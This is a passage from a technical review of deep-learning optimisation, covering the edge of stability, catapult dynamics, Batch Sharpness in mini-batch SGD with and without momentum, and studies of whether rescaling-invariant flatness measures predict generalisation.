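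In real training P keeps changing, which gives these methods a second way to regain stability. Oscillation makes the gradients larger, so the divisors grow and the steps shrink. Cohen, Damian and colleagues conclude from their central flow for RMSProp that the optimiser adapts its step sizes to the local curvature through oscillations, and also moves towards regions that allow larger steps. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) studies Adam's exact steps rather than an average path and links control of curvature near the threshold to reversals in the gradient's direction.

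Other optimisers measure the length of a step differently. In sign descent, for example, every weight moves by the same amount. Suppose the step d minimises g·d + ‖d‖²/(2η) for some norm ‖·‖, where g is the gradient. Then g·d = −‖d‖²/η, and on a quadratic the loss changes by

−‖d‖²/η + ½·dᵀHd

This is zero when dᵀHd/‖d‖² = 2/η, so the threshold is again 2/η when the same norm measures both the step and the curvature. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) extends the phenomenon to such methods, and a later paper, *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026), finds more than one threshold.

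Measured thresholds don't always match the predicted ones. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports deviations that differ systematically between optimiser families and proposes a correction that removes most of the deviations.

### Starting above the threshold

In the runs described so far, sharpness started below 2/η and rose. In 2020, Lewkowycz and colleagues studied learning rates for which sharpness already exceeds 2/η at initialisation. Some of these runs didn't diverge. Their loss rose sharply, then fell again in a flatter region where the step size was stable. Lewkowycz and colleagues called this the catapult mechanism.

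The two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)², which earlier illustrated the rescaling objection to flatness, behaves this way. Its sharpness at a minimum is a² + b². With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, and the run below starts near a minimum with sharpness 25.

| Step | a | b | Loss | a² + b² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.21 | 0.001 | 25.0 |
| 6 | 5.00 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 4.89 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 24.5 |
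| 12 | 4.49 | 1.13 | 8.4 | 21.5 |
| 14 | 3.76 | 0.84 | 2.3 | 14.8 |
| 18 | 3.57 | 0.29 | 0.0002 | 12.8 |

The loss rises several thousandfold before the run converges. If e is the error ab − 1 and λ is a² + b², a step of size η changes λ by ηe²(ηλ − 4) − 4ηe. When the error is large and alternates in sign, the first term dominates, so λ falls if η is below 4/λ and grows if η is above it. Starting from a sharpness of 25, step sizes between 0.08 and roughly 0.16 produce a catapult, and larger ones diverge.

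The run ended at a sharpness of 12.8, well below 20, whereas deep networks end very close to 2/η. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, attribute the difference to depth. They studied a chain of four weights with the loss ½(1 − xyzw)², starting with the weights equal in pairs. They proved that, for small enough η, runs from a wide range of starting points end with a sharpness between 2/η − 20η/3 and 2/η. The two-weight loss lacks the higher-order terms that bring the sharpness back so close to 2/η.

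Cohen and colleagues suggest that the edge of stability may be an endless series of small catapults. If so, raising the learning rate gradually should be safer than starting high. Each small increase lowers the stability threshold slightly, and a small burst of oscillation moves the weights to a slightly flatter region. Starting at the full rate requires one large catapult, which may fail.

Gilmer and colleagues found this pattern in real networks in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021). One of their plots, reproduced in the tutorial by Wu, Wang and Fazel, tracks λ_max and 2/η for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Without batch normalisation, the network diverged at a high learning rate. With the same settings plus warm-up, it trained stably because warm-up moved it into flatter regions. This suggests why Goyal and colleagues needed warm-up for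 their largest learning rates. Sharpness at initialisation doesn't determine the highest usable learning rate, because warm-up can lower sharpness before training reaches that rate.

Lowering the learning rate allows sharpness to rise. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examined checkpoints saved during the pretraining of five language models. Pretraining typically lowers the rate over time, and sharpness, measured by how much the models' predictions changed after random changes to the weights, rose during training. Sharpness could also have risen because training went on for longer. The 2021 experiment, which cut η abruptly in the middle of a run, is stronger evidence that the lower rate itself allows sharpening.

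### Why sharpness rises

Self-stabilisation and central flows explain why sharpness stops rising at 2/η, but its rise is harder to explain. Cohen and colleagues could not account for it in 2021, and Gan still calls the mechanism unresolved in 2026.

Depth clearly contributes to the rise in sharpness during training. When all four weights in the earlier chain start at 0.5, the output is 0.06, the target is 1, and the sharpness is 0.23. Gradient descent with small steps raises all four weights to 1, where the sharpness is 4. The output's sensitivity to each weight is the product of the other three, so growing the weights to fit the data also makes the output more sensitive to each of them. A chain of D equal weights trained to the same target ends at a sharpness of D.

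*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports experiments on real networks in which progressive sharpening was stronger with more training data, deeper networks and larger batches. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers have proved that progressive sharpening occurs in deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, but lack a quantitative explanation for it in realistic networks.

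Other small models sharpen for different reasons. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, from suitable starting points, sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η. It rises as the network's predictions on some examples move towards the decision boundary, where the factor p(1 − p) is largest. This is the reverse of the late drop in sharpness under cross-entropy. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), a solvable deep linear model trained with SGD sharpens when label noise is unevenly distributed. This model applies to small learning rates and does not produce an edge of stability.

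Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, separated the influence of the network from that of the optimiser. They trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers, including plain SGD and several forms of momentum, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards. They used batches of 4,096, large enough for training to behave much as it does with the full batch. Because momentum amplifies a steady gradient, they multiplied each learning rate by the amplification factor.

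After this adjustment, sharpness fell and then rose along nearly the same curve for all ten optimisers until each reached its own threshold. A small convolutional network and a small Vision Transformer showed the same fall and rise, but their curves were different. The rise therefore depends on the network, the data and the loss, and the optimiser determines where it stops. When the learning rate was so high that the threshold was below the initial sharpness, progressive sharpening did not occur.

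## What limits the step size in mini-batch SGD, 2023–2026

In full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness λ_max rises to about 2/η, but in SGD with small batches it levels off at a lower value. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (*SGD at the Edge of Stability*, 2026) trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so 2/η is 200. λ_max settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it settled at about 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50. The latter is well below the full-batch limit, so something else must be stopping the sharpening. Cohen and colleagues saw the same dependence on batch size in 2021 but could not explain it.

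### Curvature along the gradient

λ_max is the curvature in the single sharpest direction, and SGD's steps mostly point elsewhere. Lee and Jang, in *A new characterization of the edge of stability* (2023), therefore measured curvature along the steps. Let g be the full gradient, g_B the gradient of mini-batch B, and E the average over batches. As the analysis of single SGD steps showed, on a quadratic the full training loss stays level on average when

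E[g_BᵀHg_B] / |g|² = 2/η

With the full batch, g_B equals g and the left side is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of H, so it can't exceed λ_max. According to Andreyev and Beneventano, Lee and Jang found that this average settles at 2/η in full-batch training. So λ_max must be at least 2/η, which helps explain why it usually stays slightly above that value.

For mini-batches, Lee and Jang define the interaction-aware sharpness as E[g_BᵀHg_B] / E|g_B|², the curvature of the full loss along mini-batch gradients. The loss is level when

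interaction-aware sharpness = (2/η) · |g|² / E|g_B|²

The last factor is 1 for the full batch and smaller when gradients are noisy. If |g|² is 1 and the gradients of single examples have a total variance of 900, then E|g_B|² is 1 + 900/S, and the factor is 0.011 for batches of 10, 0.1 for 100, 0.53 for 1,000 and 0.92 for 10,000. For a given curvature, the step size at which the loss levels off grows almost in proportion to the batch size at first and then stops growing. Lee and Jang propose a rule of this shape for choosing learning rates, the Linear and Saturation Scaling Rule.

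However, the loss leveling off doesn't explain why sharpening stops. Noise alone can bring the ratio E[g_BᵀHg_B] / |g|² to 2/η, even in a very flat region. In Andreyev and Beneventano's networks, the ratio stayed near 2/η for most of training, including while curvature was still rising.

### Batch Sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano replace the full Hessian H with H_B, the Hessian of the loss on the same mini-batch that produced the gradient:

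Batch Sharpness = E[g_BᵀH_Bg_B] / E|g_B|²

To second order, a step changes the loss on its own mini-batch by −η|g_B|² + ½η²·g_BᵀH_Bg_B. Averaged over batches, this change is negative only if Batch Sharpness is below 2/η. Above that value, steps on average overshoot and raise the loss on their own mini-batches.

Take a model with one weight x, in which every example's loss has its minimum at x = 0. Half the examples have a curvature of 50 and half have a curvature of 220, and each batch contains one example. The table compares the same four quantities as a guide by the Poggio Lab at MIT.

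| Quantity | Curvature of | Direction | Divided by | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ_max | full loss | sharpest | – | 135 |
| Interaction-aware sharpness | full loss | mini-batch gradient | average squared length of mini-batch gradient | 135 |
| Gradient-noise interaction | full loss | mini-batch gradient | squared length of full gradient | 189 |
| Batch Sharpness | mini-batch loss | mini-batch gradient | average squared length of mini-batch gradient | 212 |

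Batch Sharpness is well above λ_max because sharper examples also have larger gradients and so get more weight in the average. As the batch size grows, H_B approaches H and the difference shrinks. If training holds Batch Sharpness at 2/η, λ_max should therefore settle below 2/η, and further below it for smaller batches.

Andreyev and Beneventano also state a theorem that, on a quadratic, the average squared length of the mini-batch gradients grows exponentially if Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a constant times η. The one-weight model is a counterexample. With η = 0.01, a step multiplies x by 0.5 or by −1.2, so the mean of x² is multiplied by (0.25 + 1.44)/2 = 0.845. The gradients shrink too, although Batch Sharpness is 212 and 2/η is 200. The counterexample holds despite the allowed margin, since multiplying every curvature by a large number and dividing η by it makes the margin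 negligible. In models like this one, the exact condition for mean-square stability is that the average squared curvature divided by the average curvature is at most 2/η. Batch Sharpness is the average cubed curvature divided by the average squared curvature, which is never smaller, so it can exceed 2/η while the weights are still stable.

The theorem would need extra conditions to hold, and the evidence for Batch Sharpness is experimental. Exact theory exists but is hard to apply to a network. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) derived a mean-square stability condition for any number of weights, assuming that all examples share a minimum. Mulayoff and Michaeli later dropped that assumption. Ma and Ying's condition involves a matrix with d² rows for a network of d weights, which is about 3.5 × 10¹¹ rows for the 590,000 weights of SimpleCNN.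 Batch Sharpness needs only one gradient and one Hessian-vector product per sampled batch.

The earlier conditions also apply to a fixed quadratic. They give the step sizes at which a minimum is stable, but curvature can reach that boundary in many ways, such as by rising equally for all examples or for just a few. Andreyev and Beneventano conjecture that in real networks the spread of curvature between batches grows at least as fast as λ_max.

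### Noise-driven and curvature-driven oscillation

SGD with a fixed step size never settles completely, so oscillation alone is weak evidence about the step-size limit. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish two causes. Noise-driven oscillation arises because each batch has a slightly different minimum, and it happens at any curvature. Curvature-driven oscillation arises when the curvature is too high for the step size, which makes the weights overshoot by growing amounts.

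Changing η or S mid-run distinguishes noise-driven from curvature-driven oscillation. In their model with training points at 1 and −1 and a curvature of 1, raising η from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the standard deviation of the weight from 0.23 to 0.33, where it stays. The weight diverges only for η above 2. Batch Sharpness is 1 throughout, far below the thresholds of 20 and 10. If the oscillation is curvature-driven, a larger η or a smaller batch pushes the weights out of the valley. The loss spikes, then falls in a flatter region, as in the catapults of full-batch descent.

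The researchers ran this test on networks by doubling the learning rate at different times, which halves the threshold. The loss spiked if Batch Sharpness was above the new threshold, but not if it was still below, even though in that case the gradient-noise interaction had already reached 2/η. Shrinking the batch gave the same pattern.

These interventions are the best evidence that Batch Sharpness is close to the quantity that limits the step size. λ_max can't explain their effects, because it was below 2/η both before and after the change. Reducing the batch size doesn't alter the full-batch loss surface, so λ_max is the same immediately after the switch.

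### Where λ_max ends up

In their main experiments, Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units, a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-14 on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error, at several learning rates and batch sizes. They added runs on 32,000 images and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Batch Sharpness typically rose to about 2/η and stayed there, whatever the batch size. Occasionally, SGD drew a run of unusually sharp batches. Batch Sharpness then spiked and fell, and sharpening began again.

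λ_max stopped rising when Batch Sharpness reached its plateau, and any later movement was downwards. The plateau of λ_max was lower for smaller batches in every setting. Above some critical batch size, which depended on η, it came close to its full-batch value.

λ_max also depends on the history of the run. When Andreyev and Beneventano cut η partway through, Batch Sharpness rose to its new threshold and λ_max rose too, but λ_max ended lower than in a run that had used the smaller η from the start. No formula containing only η and S can therefore give the final λ_max. They also looked for a power law linking 2/η − λ_max to the batch size and found none.

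### The sharpness gap

Liao and colleagues do offer a formula, but it also contains properties of the landscape. They start from the two equations of self-stabilisation, in which x is the displacement along the sharpest direction and y is the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η. Ordinary descent raises the sharpness at rate α, and the oscillation pushes it down with strength β. To these they add ζ, the mini-batch noise along the sharpest direction, which has mean zero and variance σ²:

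x_new = −(1 + ηy)·x − ηζ

y_new = y + η·(α − ½βx²)

The plateau follows in four steps.

1. If sharpness has stopped changing on average, the second equation requires E(x²) = 2α/β, exactly as without noise.
2. Square the first equation and average it. The noise is independent of x, so the cross term vanishes. Treating y as constant gives E(x²) = (1 + ηy)²·E(x²) + η²σ².
3. When ηy is small, (1 + ηy)² is about 1 + 2ηy, so −2ηy·E(x²) = η²σ².
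4. Substituting 2α/β for E(x²) gives y = −ηβσ²/(4α).

The sharpness therefore settles at

λ_max ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

In full-batch training, the weights keep oscillating only because sharpness keeps rising back above 2/η. Mini-batch noise causes some of the oscillation itself, so the oscillation's downward push on sharpness balances progressive sharpening at a lower λ_max. With η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 2,000,000, as in the earlier full-batch example, 2/η is 200. If σ² = 0.2, λ_max settles 10 below that, at 190. Halving the batch size doubles σ² and the gap, so λ_max settles at 180.

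Liao and colleagues tested how the gap depends on the batch size S, using the fully connected network and batches of 50 to 1,000. They measured the gap from the full-batch sharpness of 207.8 and found that it scaled as S^−1.27 instead of S^−1, so halving the batch multiplied the gap by about 2.4. The noise variance σ² scaled as S^−1.21, so the gap was almost proportional to σ², as the formula requires.

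They did not confirm the size of the gap. The predicted size is sensitive to how one measures α, so they rescaled the prediction to match the data at S = 50 and compared only the shape. The choice of baseline may also explain part of the disagreement with Andreyev and Beneventano about power laws. If the baseline is 2/η = 200, the gap at S = 1,000 is −7.4, and a negative number can't lie on a power law.

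Like the analysis without noise, the derivation assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold. It also assumes that α and β stay constant. The noise must be weak too. Without the approximation in step 3, the balance is

1 − (1 + ηy)² = η²βσ²/(2α)

The left side has a maximum of 1, at λ_max = 1/η. If the noise is stronger than that, nothing balances it and sharpness keeps falling in this model, as happens in the example when σ² exceeds 1. The mechanism can therefore hold λ_max between 1/η and 2/η but no lower, so it doesn't explain the 2018 run in which λ_max peaked at 40 per cent of 2/η, or 0.8/η.

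A more important omission is that curvature differs between batches. In the model, the noise has the same variance wherever the weights are, whereas in a real network the differences in curvature make it grow with x. If the curvatures of single examples have standard deviation s, step 2 gains a term η²(s²/S)·E(x²), and the gap becomes

ηβσ²/(4α) + ηs²/(2S)

The added term is the gap implied by Wu and colleagues' mean-square condition. Both terms are inversely proportional to S, so the scaling test can't distinguish them. The added term may be large enough to explain the measured gap alone. Wu and colleagues found s to be about 2.3 times λ_max in their networks. If the ratio were the same here, s would be about 460 and the added term would be about 21 at S = 50, compared with a measured gap of 17. This comparison is rough because the networks differ.

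Experiments by Andreyev and Beneventano suggest that noise in the Hessian helps keep λ_max below 2/η. They trained with the full batch and added artificial noise to imitate batches of 16. When they randomly reweighted the examples at each step, which changes both the gradient and the Hessian, λ_max levelled off well below 2/η, as it does under SGD. When they added noise only to the gradient, λ_max rose to 2/η, even if the noise had SGD's variance for each parameter.

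This favours the spread of curvature as the main cause, but it isn't decisive, because noise that ignores correlations between weights may be much weaker than SGD noise along the sharpest direction, where σ² is measured. Adding gradient noise with the full SGD covariance and then measuring σ² would be a better test.

### Momentum

With full-batch descent, momentum β (a different quantity from the β in the gap formula) raises the stability threshold from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η. Under SGD with small batches the effect is the opposite. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that Batch Sharpness levels off at about

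- 2(1 − β)/η for small batches,
- 2(1 + β)/η for large batches.

With η = 0.004 and β = 0.9, the small-batch level is 50 and the large-batch level is 950, compared with 500 for plain SGD. The small batches had up to 16 images, from a training set of 8,000. A wide transition separates the two regimes, and the team places much of ordinary CIFAR-10 training in it. Nesterov momentum has the same small-batch level, but for large batches it levels off at its own full-batch threshold of 339, which it reached at a batch size almost ten times smaller.

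The two sharpness levels come from the way momentum adds up past gradients. The noise in one mini-batch gradient contributes to every later step, in proportions 1, β, β² and so on, which sum to 1/(1 − β). Its total effect is that of a step size η/(1 − β), which gives a threshold of 2(1 − β)/η. When the weights oscillate without noise, successive gradients alternate in sign, so the sum is 1 − β + β² − … = 1/(1 + β) and the threshold is 2(1 + β)/η.

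For one weight and a minimum that all examples share, Andreyev and colleagues give a formula that covers both cases. If batch curvatures have mean a and variance v, the largest stable η satisfies

2/η = a/(1 + β) + v/(a(1 − β))

Without momentum, this is the mean-square condition again. The table gives the largest stable η for a = 100.

| Momentum | All batches have the same curvature | Batch curvatures have standard deviation 100 |
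| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.038 | 0.0019 |

Momentum nearly doubles the limit when the batches agree and cuts it to about a fifth when they don't.

As in the work on plain SGD, the researchers changed the settings of runs that had levelled off. They started from batches of 16, η = 0.004 and β = 0.9, where the small-batch threshold is 50. Raising β to 0.95 lowers the threshold to 25, and raising η to 0.0067 lowers it to 30. Each of these changes, like reducing the batch size, made the loss spike before Batch Sharpness settled at a lower level. The opposite changes restarted sharpening.

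With batches of 4, plain SGD with η = 0.01 and SGD with η = 0.001 and momentum β = 0.9 reached about the same λ_max, as their equal effective step size η/(1 − β) predicts, but their weights followed different paths. Raising momentum when training with small batches will therefore probably require lowering η.

The team proves that for small η and noisy batches, SGD with momentum has the same mean-square condition as plain SGD with step size η/(1 − β). They do not directly prove that Batch Sharpness sets the limit under momentum, and describe it only as an indicator. They also define it slightly differently from the earlier paper, as the average of g_BᵀH_Bg_B / |g_B|² over batches instead of a ratio of two averages. The definitions agree when all mini-batch gradients have about the same length, but in the model with curvatures of 50 and 220, the newer definition gives 135 and the older one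 212, so plateau levels from the two papers are not strictly comparable.

### Convergence with large learning rates

Stability conditions describe the region near one point. They don't establish that SGD with a large learning rate eventually fits the data. Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-Entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability*, prove this for linear classifiers with K classes when some classifier separates the training data with a margin γ. For any learning rate and any batch size, the lowest expected loss within the first t steps is at most

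[K − 1 + ln²(γ²ηt) + η²(1 + 1/S)²] / (γ²ηt)

For ten classes, γ = 0.1, a million steps and large batches, the bound is 0.0095 at η = 1, 0.0024 at η = 10 and 0.010 at η = 100. The guarantee covers arbitrarily large learning rates, but the bound is smallest at a moderate one.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues call training stable at a point if the next step doesn't raise the full loss on average. On a quadratic, this is the level-loss condition behind Lee and Jang's ratio. In their cross-entropy problem, full-batch descent stays in the stable region once it gets there. SGD can leave after an unlucky batch, but they show that with high probability it returns within a bounded number of steps, and that exits become rarer as the loss falls. The reason is specific to cross-entropy, whose curvature and gradient noise both shrink as the classifier becomes confident. Under squared error, self-stabilisation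 depends instead on the cubic term in the loss's Taylor expansion.

The stable region in the proof is tiny. With 1,000 examples, batches of 100, γ = 0.1 and η = 1, it contains only points where the loss is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The results for two-layer networks are also narrow, since only the first layer is trainable and the slope of the activation function must stay between 1/(1 + γ) and 1. For γ = 0.1, that range is 0.91 to 1, which makes the network almost linear. The proofs are useful because they show that large steps need not prevent convergence, but they give little information about where Batch Sharpness settles in a deep network.

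### Language models and Adam

Nearly all the direct evidence on Batch Sharpness comes from small image classifiers trained with squared error. The momentum experiments used models up to ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With cross-entropy, the plateau in Batch Sharpness may not last, because curvature falls sharply late in training when predictions become confident.

For larger models, the evidence concerns other measures of curvature. Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style Transformers to predict the next word with AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay, at three learning rates. They measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after rescaling it by Adam's divisors. It fell while the learning rate was warming up, stayed at the stability threshold while the rate was constant and rose again when the rate decayed. The threshold they derive is

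(2/η − γ)·(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is now the strength of the weight decay and β₁ is Adam's momentum. At β₁ = 0.9 and with weak decay, this is about 38/η. Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁, so the small-batch level for momentum would correspond to only about 2/η. These runs therefore seem to belong to the large-batch regime, where the noise between batches hardly affects the limit.

Kalra and colleagues also measured critical sharpness in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. It fell quickly at first, then rose for the rest of pretraining, which covered 4 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and through a further stage on a more specialised mix of text. The learning rate fell throughout, which raised the stability threshold. The rise in curvature is consistent with the model being at its stability limit but doesn't establish it, because curvature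 could have risen while staying well below the threshold.

A measure that works for any optimiser would make such comparisons easier. If an optimiser moves the weights by −ηd, the loss changes to second order by −η·(d·g) + ½η²·dᵀHd, which is negative as long as

dᵀHd / (d·g) < 2/η

Kim and Lee, in *A Simple and Efficient Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026), use this ratio and show that its limit stays at 2/η for momentum and adaptive methods, because the direction d already includes the optimiser's effects. They estimate it using only evaluations of the loss, so it is practical for large models. However, the ratio only indicates whether the next step lowers the loss, so, like the gradient-noise interaction, it could equal 2/η in a flat region where noise causes all the oscillation. Changing η or S during a run would distinguish this case from one where curvature contributes to the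 oscillation. Andreyev and colleagues leave the plateau levels of Adam and AdamW to future work.

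## Whether flatness predicts generalisation, 2018–2026

The stability limits don't show that flatter minima do better on new data. Testing that claim with λ_max is open to the rescaling objection, so several groups have proposed measures that don't change when a network's layers are rescaled.

### Measures that survive rescaling

Kwon and colleagues proposed adaptive sharpness in 2021. It lets each weight move in proportion to its own size. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, write it as

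max [L(w + v) − L(w)], over moves v whose ratios v_i/|w_i| form a vector of length at most ρ

If rescaling makes a weight ten times as large, its allowed move also becomes ten times as large, so the effect on the outputs is the same. At a minimum, for small ρ, the measure is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries |w_i|·|w_j|·H_ij. For the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)², all four entries are 1 at every minimum with positive weights. The largest eigenvalue is therefore 2 at both a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1, whereas λ_max of H rises from 2 to about 100. In an average-case version, the move is random and the measure depends on the trace of the same matrix.

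Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs lowers the cross-entropy and eventually the sharpness, without changing any predicted label. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also tested a version that divides each example's outputs by their standard deviation.

Petzka and colleagues (2021) proposed relative flatness, which multiplies the curvature in one layer by the size of that layer's weights. Let w_s be the weights feeding unit s of the layer, and H_{s,s′} the block of the Hessian for the weights of units s and s′. Then

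relative flatness = sum over all s and s′ of (w_s · w_s′) · Tr(H_{s,s′})

Despite the name, a lower value means a flatter minimum. Multiplying the layer by α multiplies the dot products by α² and divides the traces by α², so their products don't change. In the two-weight example, the second layer gives b² × a² = 1 at every minimum. For the last layer of a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the formula for one example simplifies to |h|²·Tr(WᵀPW) (Opazo, 2026, *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*), where h is the input to the last layer, W is the layer's weights, and P is the covariance matrix of a label drawn from the network's predicted probabilities. This is |h|² times the variance of the class weight vectors under those probabilities.

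Other measures use the Fisher matrix G, which describes how much small changes in the weights change the predicted probabilities. The Fisher–Rao norm builds on the dot product of the weights with the gradient of one example's loss, and rescaling leaves that product unchanged. In June 2026 Ahmed and colleagues proposed

S_R = Tr(G⁻¹H)

which measures curvature relative to changes in the predictions. A smooth change of coordinates with Jacobian J turns G into J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹ and, at a minimum, does the same to H. The factors of J cancel in the trace.

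The cancellation requires G to have an inverse, but G has none for exactly the networks that prompted the objection. Moving along the curve ab = 1 changes no prediction, so G has a zero eigenvalue there, and every ReLU network has such directions. In practice Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonals and add a damping constant. If the constant is 0.01, the measure becomes the sum of H_ii/(G_ii + 0.01). In the two-weight example with squared error, H_ii equals G_ii, and this sum is 1.98 at a = b = 1 but 1.50 at a = 10. If labels occur with exactly the probabilities that the network predicts, H equals G, so S_R is the number of weights and is the same at every such minimum. Ahmed and colleagues report that S_R tracks test performance better than Tr(H) does on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they compared small networks across optimisers, batch sizes and learning rates, so hyperparameters may explain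 the correlation.

### Ranking thousands of networks

A correlation is more convincing if it holds when many settings vary. Jiang and colleagues tried three values each of batch size, learning rate, optimiser, weight decay, dropout, depth and width, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They trained each network until its cross-entropy reached 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not affect the results, and compared more than 40 measures with the generalisation gap.

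They scored each measure with Kendall's τ. For every pair of networks, they checked whether the network with the higher measure also had the larger generalisation gap. τ is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so a τ of 0.484 means the measure ranks about 74 per cent of pairs correctly. They also computed τ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting, then averaged the results into a score Ψ. A measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth but otherwise guessed would get a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

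| Measure | τ | Ψ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case sharpness, moves proportional to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound, ordinary moves | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Path norm (sums products of weights along paths through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound from the layers' largest singular values | −0.537 | −0.434 |

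The best measure in the table is the inverse of the largest change to the weights, relative to their size, that keeps the training error at or below 10 per cent even in the worst direction. Taking the size of the weights into account clearly helped, but the Fisher–Rao norm did little better than chance, so invariance to rescaling isn't enough to make a measure predict generalisation well.

Jiang and colleagues also scored a cruder prediction that ranks networks by the training setting itself, for example by assuming that a higher learning rate gives a smaller generalisation gap.

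| Setting that varies | τ from the setting itself | τ from proportional sharpness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 0.733 | 0.762 |
| Batch size | 0.652 | 0.570 |
| Weight decay | 0.735 | 0.741 |
| Depth | 0.909 | 0.824 |
| Dropout | 0.969 | 0.148 |
| Width | 0.171 | 0.269 |
| Optimiser | −0.055 | 0.297 |

When only the learning rate varies, sharpness predicts the generalisation gap about as well as the learning rate does. The step-size limit could explain this even if flatness has no effect on test accuracy, since a larger learning rate forces sharpness down and may improve accuracy for another reason. Jiang and colleagues tried to remove such effects by measuring how much information sharpness gives about the gap once up to two settings are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, proportional sharpness scored 0.054. For comparison, the true gap plus random noise scored 0.050 when the noise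 had a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.164 when it was 0.02. Sharpness gives only a little information about the gap beyond what the settings give.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to the averaging because it can hide cases where a measure fails badly. They argue that a theory of generalisation should not fail badly anywhere in the range it covers. They trained new networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying the learning rate, width, depth, training set size and dataset. Each test compared two configurations that differed in one setting, with ten random seeds for each, and they discarded comparisons in which the difference in test error was within the noise. Across 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one pair of configurations.

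One bad pair among thousands is enough to fail a measure, so the results for each setting are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and measures based on weight norms did best when the learning rate varied. Width was hard to test because differences exceeded the noise in only 328 of 4,000 comparisons. Many measures failed in most comparisons of depth. A flatness measure that accounts for weight size did well between three and four layers but failed completely between four and five. Nearly all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily. *Position* (2025) still describes many generalisation measures as fragile.

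Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a measure can predict generalisation well without causing it. A support vector machine finds the smallest weights that separate two classes with a fixed margin, and the norm of those weights gives a good bound on its error. But multiplying the weights by ten after training increases the norm without changing any classification. The norm is informative only because of how training chose the weights, and the same may be true of sharpness.

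### Adaptive sharpness in larger networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts generalisation better on networks closer to those in current use. They looked for a strong correlation between sharpness and test error, or at least good test error in the flattest networks. They compared only networks with the same architecture, because a different architecture has a different loss surface. This excluded comparisons between networks of different depths, for which sharpness had one of its highest scores in the 2019 study.

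Their first set consisted of 56 vision Transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent. The correlation between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. With the outputs normalised, this sharpness measure separated networks trained with dropout, or with the related method of skipping layers at random, from those trained without either, but the two groups didn't differ consistently in test error.

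These networks had not completely fitted their training data, so the loss still had a slope, and a worst-case search may have measured that slope more than the curvature. The researchers therefore also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1 per cent training error. They tried 12 definitions of sharpness and several values of ρ.

Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets together, τ was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on output normalisation. Augmentation changed both accuracy and sharpness, and the correlation within each group didn't hold between groups. The Transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups, and τ was −0.68 without normalisation. Many Transformers had the same test error despite tenfold differences in sharpness. In both architectures,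 lower sharpness mostly went with a higher learning rate.

They then asked whether any one definition could work for all data, using a model simple enough to solve. It predicts with a linear function whose coefficients are β_i = u_i·v_i, and training adjusts u and v. With suitably rescaled moves and uncorrelated inputs,

- average-case adaptive sharpness is proportional to the sum of the |β_i|,
- worst-case adaptive sharpness is proportional to the largest |β_i|.

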